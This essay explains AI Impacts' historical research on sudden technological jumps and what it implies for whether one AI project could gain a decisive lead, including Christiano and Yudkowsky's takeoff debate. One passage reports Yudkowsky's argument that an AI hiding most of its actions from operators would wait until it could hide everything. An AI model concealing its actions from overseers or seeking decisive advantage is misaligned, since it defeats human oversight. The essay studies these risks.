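# AI Impacts' research on sudden technological progress, and what it implies for one AI project's lead

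## Why AI Impacts looked to history, 2015 to 2018

AI Impacts is a research group that studies how advanced AI is likely to develop. Between 2015 and 2020, its lead researcher, Katja Grace, and her colleagues searched the history of technology for sudden jumps, inventions that beat everything before them by decades' worth of ordinary progress. They wanted to know how often such jumps happen because a jump in AI might put one project so far ahead of the others that nobody could resist it.

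People had argued about that possibility for years. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, debated it with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky thought that a single project's AI could outgrow the rest of the world by improving itself. Hanson expected gradual progress spread across many contributors, and he thought the first AIs would be uploaded human brains. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that the idea about uploads has aged badly. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom took the possibility of a single winner seriously. He called the winner's position a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other strengths large enough to allow complete world domination. That October, in *Superintelligence 7*, Grace (2014) led an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the idea.

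To turn the dispute into something they could check, Grace and her colleagues needed a way to measure jumps. A trend is the record of one measure of a technology over time, such as the longest bridge span in the world. A discontinuity is an advance that puts a trend at least ten years ahead of where its past rate of progress would have put it. For example, if the record span has been growing by ten metres a year and a new bridge beats the record by 300 metres, that gain would have taken thirty years at the old rate, so the bridge is a discontinuity of roughly thirty years. A large discontinuity is one of a hundred years or more, and a robust discontinuity lies clearly outside any plausible continuation of the past trend.

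The other tool is the base rate, which is how often an event happens in a comparison group, used as a starting estimate for a new case. If one in fifty past technologies had made a sudden jump, a one-in-fifty chance would be a fair first guess for AI, before considering what is special about it.

Grace explained this approach to Filan in a 2021 podcast interview, *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*. Some questions are too big to answer directly, such as whether there will be an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. The group therefore breaks such questions into smaller ones until it reaches something it can look up, for instance whether fairly good cotton gins existed before Eli Whitney's. If someone says AI will probably see a huge jump, the natural check is whether other things see huge jumps, and whether AI differs from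 them in a way that makes jumps more likely. Other technologies also offer far more cases than AI does. Grace felt that people rarely check their abstract claims in this way. For example, many believed that AI passes quickly from mediocre to superhuman skill, though chess programs had taken about fifty years to do it. She also gave a more practical reason, which was that her background in human ecology and philosophy left her less well equipped to run projects that depend on expertise in machine learning.

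### The link between jumps and leads

The argument appears in full in AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), published on 23 February and last updated in May 2020. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever human minds can do. Grace announced the page on 24 February in *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), where she began by asking whether advanced AI will let a handful of people or AI systems seize control of the world. She had found the debate disappointing because people seldom seemed to change each other's minds. Much of the evidence was also confined to private conversations, and she hoped a written list would help.

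AI Impacts connected jumps to leads in a few lines. A discontinuity on the path to AGI "lends itself to" three things: one party gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a single important moment of deployment, and other very sudden and surprising events. The first two "arguably" require some large discontinuity. It follows that planning for them matters only as far as a discontinuity is likely. (The passage puts no figure on "large". The count of past cases on the same page starts at around ten years, well short of the hundred that the word later came to mean.)

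No defence of that "arguably" follows, although the rest of the argument depends on it. Grace did not treat the link as a strict rule. She thought somebody could take over the world "without a step change in anything", but this seemed less likely to her, and she left the arguments for another time. Daniel Kokotajlo challenged the link directly in 2019.

If the link holds, one must still estimate the chance of a jump, which AI Impacts did in two steps. It first asked how likely a discontinuity would be for a technology it knew nothing in particular about. It concluded that jumps of more than about ten years of progress are rare. At the time, it had verified around five and knew of several other likely cases, but had not finished searching. A footnote lists nuclear weapons, high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars and "somewhat faster aeroplanes". Of these, the group thought only nuclear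 weapons were arguably very important.

AI Impacts counted five cases but did not give the number of trends in which a jump could have turned up, which is also needed to calculate a rate. Its description of the base rate as "extremely low" was therefore closer to an informed impression than a measurement, at least until the group finished its study in 2020.

AI Impacts also limited the claim to "natural and desirable" measures, which people care about and try to improve. It expected to find plenty of jumps in contrived measures and thought them uninteresting. For example, miles travelled per dollar will jump around more for one brand of scooter than for scooters in general, and more for scooters than for transport as a whole. The group also set aside a measure's first rise above zero, because even an unremarkable event like building the first scooter of a new model would count as infinitely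 many years of progress in the number of such scooters.

This last exclusion could leave out cases relevant to AGI, which would be the first of its kind. Its first version might already score well on an important measure that nobody had been able to record before. AI Impacts replied that an important new ability would also show up in older, broader measures. It is hard to imagine an AI whose new trait transforms the economy without causing a jump in, say, the ability to turn resources into profit. The group acknowledged that it might not have looked properly at very broad measures like this one.

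### Why AI might be different

AI Impacts then asked whether AI is unusually prone to jumps. It reviewed eleven arguments that AI is, and found them "uncompelling, but not decisively so". The arguments most relevant to one project's lead are about the intelligence explosion, thresholds above which a technology becomes much more valuable, and how easily a finished system can be copied.

Technological progress relies mostly on human brains, which nobody has yet improved very much. Once AI does AI research, that limit goes away, and each advance makes the next one easier and quicker. AI Impacts answered that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough, or for long enough, to dominate everything around them. Anyone who expects this loop to be an exception needs a further reason, and the group knew of none, though it suspected that others might have one. This is another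 appeal to base rates, but this time AI Impacts had not counted cases to support it. AI Impacts also conceded that an intelligence explosion "would not strictly be a discontinuity", because each step would be only a little faster than the one before. This complicates the link between jumps and leads, because a project inside such a loop might leave its rivals behind without making any single advance that a search for jumps would detect.

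According to the argument from payoff thresholds, smooth progress in a technology can have sudden effects. Boats gradually get better until one can reach the next island. In the same way, smooth progress in AI might suddenly change its economic value, or its owner's ability to take over the world. AI Impacts thought theory suggested the opposite, that a threshold may make the technology itself jump but not its value for money. Suppose a gun that fires at just over 500 metres per second is a hundred times more useful than one that fires at just under 500, and that today's guns fire at 100. Buyers will pay a hundred times more for the faster gun, so manufacturers will put more effort into it until it costs nearly a hundred times more to make. When it arrives, the speed of guns may jump, but value for money does not, because the much better gun has a much higher price. Nuclear weapons seem to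 fit this pattern, since explosive power per unit of mass jumped but cost-effectiveness did not obviously do so.

AI Impacts called this a theoretical argument and did not know how well the evidence supports it. The argument is also weaker when applied to an AI project's lead, because value for money decides purchases but may not decide wars. An army that paid too much for fast guns still has an advantage if no other army has them. On the other hand, a visible prize would attract several manufacturers, and their competition to reach the same threshold is a reason to expect that others would soon follow the first one past it.

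Another argument for a sudden jump is that software is easy to copy. A project might spend years on its first AGI and soon afterwards run a huge number of them, which looks like a jump in the total intelligence at work in the world. AI Impacts thought this argument rested on a confusion. Nearly every product takes much less effort to make again than to make the first time, yet jumps are rare, because the new product usually replaces something slightly worse that also existed in many copies. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines, for example, but those machines already have one that is almost as good. If human-level AGI had appeared in 2018, it would have spread fast and changed a great deal, but it would already have been a discontinuity on other measures before anyone copied it. Copying can amplify a jump, but AI Impacts could not see how it would create one.

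In a variant of this argument, searching for a workable design probably takes more computing power than training it, and training takes more than running it, so whoever finds the design will have the hardware to run vast numbers of copies immediately. AI Impacts gave the same reply but was less confident in it, and thought it might have missed a stronger form of the argument. The reply leaves out who owns the slightly worse systems. If competitors own them, copying gives the leader little advantage. If the leading project built them all and kept them to itself, the rest of the world has nothing comparable to copy.

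### What would have changed the group's mind

For almost every argument, AI Impacts wrote down what would make it more persuasive. The intelligence explosion could become a strong argument if someone found good reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent feedback loop, or if quantitative models based on how the parts of the loop relate today suggested very fast growth in intelligence. Historical data could also shift the group's view, such as evidence that technologies that end up valuable tend to start high or arrive with a jump.

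Some people had told AI Impacts that AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and shogi, was a discontinuity in the ability to play many games with one system. The group had not looked into this, nor had it examined other AI progress closely for jumps. If recent AI progress turned out to include at least one substantial discontinuity, on a measure that people had already been working to improve, the group would think further ones around AGI more likely. It would raise its estimate by more than the extra case alone justified, because the finding would suggest that the popular expectation of a jump was sound even though nobody had given a good explicit argument for it. Grace took that expectation seriously, writing that many people who had thought about the matter gave a sudden, local takeoff a substantial probability, so she was "probably missing things".

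### Christiano's "Takeoff speeds"

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, had what Grace called "basically the same idea at the same time". His essay "Takeoff speeds" came out on 24 February 2018, the same day as her announcement, and it supplies the mechanism that AI Impacts had left out. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would bring economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later discussed this argument in a long written exchange. If it is right, a project that finishes first will face rivals with something nearly as strong, provided that the earlier systems are not all its own. Christiano thought history mostly supported his view. He named nuclear weapons as the best counterexample, but said the physics behind them was unusual because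 there is a natural gap between the energy in chemical and nuclear fuels, and a chain reaction needs a large minimum scale.

Yudkowsky mostly accepted the first part but rejected the second, arguing that a precursor can contain nearly all of the technology and have almost none of the effect. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of what makes a human brain work, but less than 10% of the human impact on the environment. Similarly, an AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing from its operators will wait to act until it can hide everything. Christiano and AI Impacts both replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for the things humans are now so good at, whereas engineers will try to make AI useful at every stage. That is a fair reason to distrust the analogy, but a weaker reason to expect smooth progress, because, as Yudkowsky pointed out, showing that AI need not follow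 evolution's path doesn't show which path it will take.

Christiano also provided the debate's working definitions of slow and fast takeoff. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In a fast takeoff, the first one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling. In the fast case, Christiano wrote, "Whoever builds AGI has a decisive strategic advantage."

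Christiano's term "slow takeoff" is misleading, because output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. In recent times it has grown by roughly 3% a year, which means doubling takes more than twenty years. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) notes that Bostrom used "slow" for takeoffs that last decades or centuries, and "fast" for those that last minutes to days. Christiano's slow takeoff could easily take months or years, which Bostrom called moderate. The same page applies Christiano's ratio to the whole of economic history, looking for times when output doubled in some number of years without first doubling in four times as many. This happened only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, at some point in the six thousand years before that, for which records are thin.

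Progress can be gradual and still leave very little time. Astral Codex Ten compared it to the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away, but nobody would want to ski down. The comparison appeared in a discussion of a later model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that significantly superhuman systems would follow within another year. On that schedule, a rival twelve months behind would trail by a third of the three-year period.

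## The 2020 study: how jumps were measured and what was found

AI Impacts published its full results in April 2020. It now had both a list of jumps and a count of the trends it had checked, so it could calculate rates. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the main cases and Grace's interpretation of them. Several other people had worked on the research, especially Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo.

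### How the group measured a jump

The group began by collecting technologies that people thought might have jumped. It asked on Facebook and Quora, searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs, and offered a bounty of $50 to $500 for strong historical examples, as Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reported. This produced around ninety suggestions, about fifty of which the group had not examined, or had only partly examined, in December 2019, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. Because the group sought out technologies that seemed to have jumped, its results give at most a loose upper limit on how often technologies jump in general.

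The group then had to choose a measure for each suggestion. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, for example, might have changed the amount of cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of ginning a dollar's worth of cotton, or the number of injuries to workers. The choice depended largely on what data the group could find, much of which came from Wikipedia.

Researchers next estimated how fast progress had been before each new record. They judged whether the trend up to that point had been linear, growing by the same amount each year, or exponential, growing by the same percentage. They then calculated the average rate of progress between the previous record and an earlier one. If progress had recently sped up, they could start from a later date, but generally only after two fast advances in a row, so that a single jump did not reset the expected rate.

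For a linear trend, the size of a jump is:

jump in years = (new record − old record) ÷ past yearly rate − years since the old record

The George Washington Bridge in New York shows how the size of a jump is calculated. The record for the longest suspension span rose from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929 (Korzekwa 2020, *Description vs simulated prediction*). That is 388 metres in 103 years, or about 3.8 metres a year. The bridge opened in 1931 with a span of 1,067 metres, beating the record by 503 metres. At the old rate, that would have taken about 134 years. Subtracting the two years since the previous record gives a jump of 132 years, the figure in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length*. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a century's worth of progress that comes all at once after a century of stagnation doesn't count as a jump.

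For an exponential trend, the formula uses ratios instead of differences:

jump in years = ln(new record ÷ old record) ÷ past yearly growth rate − years since the old record

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the growth rate is the logarithm of the past increase, divided by the years it took. The calculation is easier to follow in doublings. Grace wrote that explosives had gone from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power over roughly a thousand years, which is one doubling every five hundred years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. That is another eleven doublings, or about 5,600 years of progress at the earlier rate. Using more detailed data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at around 7,000 years, and at more than 3,000 years on the two other fits the group tried.

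The choice of curve hardly matters for nuclear weapons, but it can matter a great deal for smaller jumps. If the longest bridge span had been growing exponentially, at about 1.1% a year, the same figures would make the George Washington Bridge a jump of about 54 years, too small to count as a large jump. AI Impacts found that the bridge remained a discontinuity in each of several linear fits, but acknowledged that the record of bridge spans isn't close to linear or exponential.

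Finally, Grace judged which discontinuities were robust, which ruled out some of the largest. The Eiffel Tower was, by the formula, about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built. But people had built almost nothing taller than the largest pyramid in the previous four thousand years, and when past progress is that slow, any real advance counts as thousands of years of progress. Columbus's second voyage scored 1,465 years for speed across the Atlantic, mainly because the only recent crossing to compare it with was his first, when he didn't know the route.

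Korzekwa also pointed out that hindsight changes the trend. When aeroplanes first crossed the Atlantic, it was unclear whether steamships had been getting faster linearly or exponentially. Later crossings by ship show that progress was linear, and at that rate ships would have needed about 500 years to match the first flight. A forecaster at the time might have assumed exponential progress and been wrong by far less. The group mostly described what happened, because it is hard to say what a forecaster would have predicted. Its figures therefore don't directly measure how surprised people would have been.

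### What the group found

The group examined 38 trends. (Grace's post gives 37 at the start and 38 in its summary.) AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated with the final results, reports 88 discontinuities produced by 63 separate events. Of the 88, 39 were large and 20 were robust. Only 14 were both, and these came from ten events, since one event can cause a jump in several trends.

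| Event | Year | What jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
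| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers, and of weapons, across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

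Grace expected the data to contain many small errors. She wouldn't have been surprised if more work changed one or two entries on this list, but she would have been surprised if it added or removed more than three.

Some of these jumps mattered much less than their size suggests. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The cable also failed after about a month. The second cable scored almost as highly because it was compared with this very poor one, but Korzekwa noted that it only performed about as well as a typical good cable of its day. Anyone who knew about telegraphs on land could have guessed what a working cable would do, but not when somebody would pay for one.

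The group calculated the rate of large, robust discontinuities in several ways:

- 32% of the trends (12 of the 38) had at least one.
- The average trend had 0.001 a year, a yearly chance of about 0.1%.
- On average, 1.4% of the new data points in a trend were jumps of this kind.
- On average, 14% of a trend's total progress came from them.

The second and fourth figures look very different because a jump takes almost no time but produces a lot of progress. The chance of a jump in a particular year is about one in a thousand. But if the worry is about one particular level of ability, such as the level at which AI could take over AI research, the relevant figure is how often a technology passes a given level in the middle of a jump. For these trends, that happens about one time in seven.

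Grace concluded that discontinuities, especially large ones, were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". Many early suggestions had turned out not to be jumps, which she had taken as a sign that there were few to find. Better suggestions came in later, and the group found jumps where it wasn't looking for them, so she decided that it had been bad at searching. Using more systematic methods, the group also found many cases that don't look remarkable to the naked eye, though she was less sure that these matter.

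### What caused the jumps

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic caused a jump in crossing speed because aeroplanes had gained enough range, not because they had suddenly become much faster. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour in 1903, which ocean liners would average by 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and the crossing was at least 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes kept getting faster while their range grew, so when John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing in 1919, in a modified bomber, the record rose by sixteen years of improvements in speed at once. They flew about four times as fast as the best liner.

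An intercontinental missile's speed and range are tied together. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so, like a thrown ball, it has to start fast to go far. Grace estimated that even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, a speed that was hundreds of years ahead of the trend in the late 1950s. To keep the jump below a hundred years, the missile would have had to travel at less than 2,314 knots, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* (2020) shows that at this speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres. Once rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes, a large jump was bound to happen when rockets could reach across the Atlantic. It could not have been predicted from the trend for Atlantic crossings alone, but Grace thought that somebody watching rockets could have predicted it.

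Like Christiano, AI Impacts attributed most of the jump made by nuclear weapons to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. The Manhattan Project also cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably much more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. The two causes are hard to separate. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that the prospect of such a powerful weapon may have attracted the money. Physicists mostly came to believe such weapons were possible around 1939, and there was little point in spending small sums each year on something that would clearly need a huge investment before it worked.

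People often compare AI to nuclear weapons for a different reason. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, pointed out that Yudkowsky's analogy is about how a single pile of nuclear fuel goes quickly from almost inert to extremely reactive as more material is added. The 7,000-year jump is about how far the first bomb was ahead of earlier explosives, so it is not evidence for his analogy.

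A record can jump simply because somebody is willing to pay for something that others consider a waste of money. The Great Eastern seems to have existed mainly because the celebrated engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel wanted to build it. It was about six times larger by volume than any other ship afloat, and more than forty years passed before anyone built a longer one. It failed commercially. Brunel had designed it to carry passengers to the Far East, but there was never enough demand, and its cargo holds were apparently never full. The Paris Gun was also impractical. The German army used it to shell Paris from 75 miles away, but its shells were small and it could hit only targets the size of a city. Grace suspected that such a gun had been possible for some time and that nobody had thought it worth building.

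### The Great Eastern and hyperbolic growth

The Great Eastern's jump also depends heavily on the assumed trend. AI Impacts had no long record for ships in general, so it compared the Great Eastern with the Royal Navy's largest warships. Assuming an exponential trend, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) gives a jump of 416 years in tonnage (an old measure of cargo capacity) and 407 years in displacement (the ship's weight).

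But the warships had not been growing exponentially. Exponential growth always takes the same time to double. The warships were doubling faster and faster, which fits a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. AI Impacts found that tonnage closely followed this formula, where c and d are constants:

tonnage = (1 ÷ (c × year + d))^(1/3)

The part in the inner brackets shrinks over time and reaches zero in about 1869, when the formula predicts ships of unlimited size. The Great Eastern was launched in 1858, so it can't have been more than 11 years ahead of this trend, however large it was. On the hyperbolic trends, its two jumps shrink from about 400 years to 11 and 13, and the Royal Navy's ships show no discontinuities.

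Neither curve is obviously the right one. The hyperbola fits the past better, but it reaches infinite ship size in 1869, so it was about to fail. This ambiguity matters for AI because an intelligence explosion could also produce growth that is faster than exponential. Such progress might appear as a series of large jumps when measured against an exponential trend, but would look regular against a hyperbolic one.

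### Where jumps were common

Jumps were concentrated in what the group called product features. These are characteristics of things people use that are good to have but aren't the main point, such as the size of a ship. These 16 trends had an average of 4.6 discontinuities each, and the other 22 had 0.7. Grace acknowledged that the difference could partly reflect which trends people suggested and which are easy to measure.

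Nuclear weapons fit the pattern, since they jumped in power per unit of weight but not clearly in cost-effectiveness. AI Impacts estimated that TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, in 2014 dollars. The same explosive power from an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 counting only the cost of making another bomb, or $111,000 including the cost of developing the first. The comparison is rough, because the TNT price leaves out the other parts of a conventional bomb. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* offers one explanation, which is that people search hard for improvements in the things they care about most and can find many small ones. If so, the overall usefulness of AI should improve more smoothly than any one of its skills.

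Fifteen of the trends also had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The ceramic superconductor of 1987, for example, was 140 years ahead of the trend, and at about that time the rise in the record temperature sped up from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*. Likewise, the Pyramid of Djoser was 62.5 metres tall, and within about a century the Egyptians had built one of 146.5 metres. Grace called the link between discontinuities and changes in the rate of progress a quick observation that needed checking. Some overlap is also to be expected, because when records are sparse, a sudden increase in speed will look like a jump at the next data point. But if the link is real, a jump is a sign that more fast progress is coming.

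Progress can also speed up sharply without a discontinuity. The land speed record had recently been rising by 1.8 miles an hour each year, and that rate increased to 164 around the time jet-propelled cars arrived. Yet no single car was ten years ahead of the trend when measured against the record's whole history. The printing press did not cause a clear jump in the number of books either, but its doubling time fell from 104 years to 43.

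### The two AI trends

Two of the 38 trends were about AI, and neither had a discontinuity. The first was the rating of the best chess program on a Swedish list, which tests programs against each other on standard hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* shows the rating rising so steadily from 1984 to 2018 that a jump of just four years' progress, in 2008, stands out. That year the list's organisers moved some programs to faster computers, and a much stronger program also arrived. The rating did not jump in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

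The other was the share of photographs that programs mislabelled in ImageNet, an annual image-recognition contest. In 2010 and 2011, every team got at least 25% wrong. In 2012, AlexNet, a neural network, got 16.4% wrong. AI Impacts reports in *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* that this was three years ahead of the trend, or four or six years ahead under two other ways of scaling the error rate.

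The chess result is much stronger evidence than the ImageNet one. Chess has a record of more than thirty years, while the ImageNet contest had been running for only two years before AlexNet entered, so there was barely a trend to compare it with. The raw error rate had also been falling so quickly that even a program that made no mistakes would have been only about ten years ahead, which made a ten-year jump almost impossible. In one year, AlexNet lowered that rate by roughly nine percentage points, which would have taken about four years at the earlier pace.

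## How far the base rate can be trusted, for technology and for AI

AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to jump, so its figure of 32% for large, robust discontinuities is only a "loose upper bound" for similar technologies. Even that bound could be too low, because AI Impacts studied some trends for fairly short periods and acknowledged that it may have missed jumps outside them.

A better estimate would start from a list of technologies compiled without jumps in mind. In 2020 the forecaster Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, read about each one and judged whether its history contained a discontinuity. He thought 19 did, 13 might and 18 probably didn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities "big", including aviation, printing, radar and nuclear weapons.

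Sempere's 12 big discontinuities out of 50 give a rate of 24%. To compare this with the AI Impacts figure, he assumed that a closer investigation would find a third of them to be large and robust, which leaves four out of 50, or 8%. He suspected that this was too strict, because requiring jumps to be robust excludes those without good data. For example, AI Impacts had left out the fall in book prices after the printing press.

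Sempere also estimated a yearly rate. Excluding printing, his big discontinuities came an average of 88 years after 1750 or after work on the technology began, whichever was later. That is about 1% a year for technologies that jump at all. If about one technology in ten ever makes a large, robust jump, the overall rate is 0.1% a year, the same as AI Impacts found. This only weakly confirms AI Impacts' rate, because it depends on his guess that a third would survive.

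For AI, he raised the chance of a large, robust discontinuity from about 10% to 30%, with a yearly rate of perhaps 2% if AI is the kind of technology that has such discontinuities. He said he had no principled method for this adjustment and might change it substantially with more thought.

A researcher at AI Impacts replied that the 24% and the 32% describe different stages of one process. The group collected data only on suggestions that still looked promising after some quick research, and 32% of these strong candidates turned out to have a large, robust jump. Sempere's 24% was an estimate of the share of technologies that would become strong candidates. Multiplying 24% by 32% gives about 8%, and Sempere got the same result by assuming a third instead of 32%.

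The researcher thought 8% might still be too high for a single technology, because some of Sempere's entries are broad fields, such as robotics, each containing many technologies that could produce a jump. Other entries are as narrow as condoms. Sempere sorted his list to check, and found big discontinuities in 24% of both the broad and the narrow entries. With five cases in one group and seven in the other, this is weak evidence. The researcher was also unsure which kind of entry AI resembles. AI is a broad field, but many jumps within it would be harmless. A sudden improvement in diagnosing cancer doesn't seem concerning, for example, though one in predicting geopolitics might be.

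### Years, records and levels

The base rate also depends on its unit. As an illustration, suppose that AI behaves like the average trend in the 2020 study. At 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one large, robust discontinuity in the next ten years is:

1 − 0.999^10 ≈ 1%

But AI Impacts also found that 1.4% of new data points were jumps of this kind. If each data point is a new record, the chance of at least one jump in the next twenty records is:

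1 − 0.986^20 ≈ 25%

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many AI tests into a single score. Nine models in turn held the top score between the end of March 2025 and early March 2026, about one every six weeks. At that pace, twenty more records would take a little over two years. The yearly rate gives a chance of about 0.2% for the same period, more than a hundred times lower.

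Neither a rate per record nor a rate per year suits AI very well. In the historical trends, new records were often many years apart, so each had plenty of time to get far ahead of the last. A model that arrives six weeks after its predecessor has had much less. But a year of AI research in 2026 contains far more work than a year of shipbuilding in 1700, so a rate per calendar year probably understates the chance of sudden progress. The yearly rate also depends on the averaging method. AI Impacts got 0.1% by giving each trend equal weight, but only about 0.02% by pooling all the years, because a few trends include thousands of years with poor data.

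The 14% chance of passing a given level in the middle of a jump does not depend on time, but it also comes from trends that the group chose for their jumps. In a later discussion of Sempere's survey, one commenter accepted 24% as a reasonable chance that a field will have a big discontinuity at some point, but thought a very large one just as AI reached human level was much less likely, perhaps 5% or lower. The commenter reasoned that people have worked on AI for sixty years and have probably found most of the easy improvements, and that nobody can point to a coming breakthrough comparable to nuclear fission. The commenter admitted that this last reason might partly reflect hindsight, since the bomb may look more predictable now than it did beforehand.

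### Smooth in hindsight

Hindsight is a more general problem for this kind of research. A reader commenting on Sempere's post objected that almost any development looks continuous to somebody who searches enough archives and tries enough measures. By that standard, the coronavirus pandemic was continuous because the number of cases followed a smooth curve. The reader suggested asking instead whether a development was sudden for other large groups, given how fast they could make decisions. By this test, the arrival of European ships was sudden for the Aztecs, even though the ships may have improved gradually.

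Sempere answered that he hadn't explained jumps away. Radar went through several versions during the Second World War, each slightly less bad than the last, but he still counted it as a discontinuity because progress was so fast. It also passed the reader's test, since German submarines became much less effective once the Allies had it. If he had mistaken some jumps for gradual progress, 12 out of 50 would be too low.

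That is a good defence of his count, but the objection applies more strongly to AI Impacts because its results depend on fitted curves. For example, the size records of Royal Navy warships go from seventeen discontinuities to none if the trend is assumed to be hyperbolic. The group did at least report both results, and it tried to use measures that people already cared about. Hindsight can also make a jump look bigger, as Korzekwa showed with the first transatlantic flight.

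Yudkowsky made a related point in his 2021 debate with Christiano, arguing that nobody can tell from a smooth line on a graph when particular abilities will arrive. He returned to it in November 2026, when OpenAI published a chart of how well its successive models predict text. "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on the chart, he wrote (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). This weakens any argument that infers a lack of surprises from smooth trends, but it doesn't show that the abilities themselves will jump.

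Christiano's preferred measure, world output, partly avoids the problem, because nobody has to guess in advance which ability will matter. But good historical data on world output is scarce. AI Impacts found two ancient doublings that were too sudden for Christiano's four-to-one ratio. The earlier one came roughly when farming began. Growth before that was so slow that a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years, and the ratio allows only 24,000. Output also doubled in the three centuries after 1300, having fallen over the previous two. This nearly counted as a third case, but AI Impacts excluded it because an earlier doubling had been fast enough.

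The Industrial Revolution doesn't qualify either, since slower doublings came before it. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* calls growth of this kind "continuous, but fast". Two cases in twelve thousand years sounds very rare, but of the two great changes in how economies grow, farming and industry, one was a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition. Two changes are too small a sample to give a useful probability.

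### Jumps in spending

Sempere had raised his estimate for AI partly because of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It had 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), while the previous largest model, which Microsoft had introduced a few months earlier, had 17 billion. A commenter replied that this was a nearly perfect example of continuous progress, because OpenAI had noticed that language models improve predictably with size, built a bigger one, and got the improvement it expected. Any jump, in the commenter's view, was in spending, which people can forecast separately.

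Another participant pointed out that several of the jumps in the 2020 study also came from spending. A government might be running a secret Manhattan Project for AI, and a model that continued the trend in predicting text could still have jumped in reasoning or writing code. (Both agreed that GPT-3 itself probably hadn't jumped in any strategically important way.)

The first commenter then estimated that a five-year secret project by the United States would have cost about $1 trillion, ten thousand times as much as the largest AI projects of the time. But the computing power used in the largest training runs had been doubling roughly every three and a half months. At that rate it would grow ten-thousandfold in slightly under four years, so AI Impacts would not count even this project as a discontinuity.

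The commenter took the result as a reason to think discontinuities in AI are unlikely. The result is also a reason to doubt the ten-year threshold, because a project with ten thousand times its rivals' budget could clearly surprise them.

### AI progress since 2024

More recent data show AI progress speeding up, though not on every measure or at the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates the speedup to around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. During the same months, developers gave models more computing power for answering and relied more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. But one of Epoch AI's four measures, based on the test WeirdML V2, shows no acceleration. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggested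 recent training had not focused on.

A company's own progress can change more abruptly than the industry's. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running collection of short posts that began that year, argues that the 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's. The top score on Epoch AI's index began to rise about twice as fast because the scores of OpenAI's models did, and OpenAI then led for a while. Anthropic's models showed no change until late 2025, when their progress also roughly doubled in speed. On this reading, the two apparent speed-ups in the industry's best models were one speed-up at each company. nostalgebraist suspected that Anthropic had simply benefited from reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, whereas others credited AI systems that help with programming.

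The largest recent change is in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. The model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, despite the risk of helping competitors, because he wanted AI companies to use it in shared safety standards.

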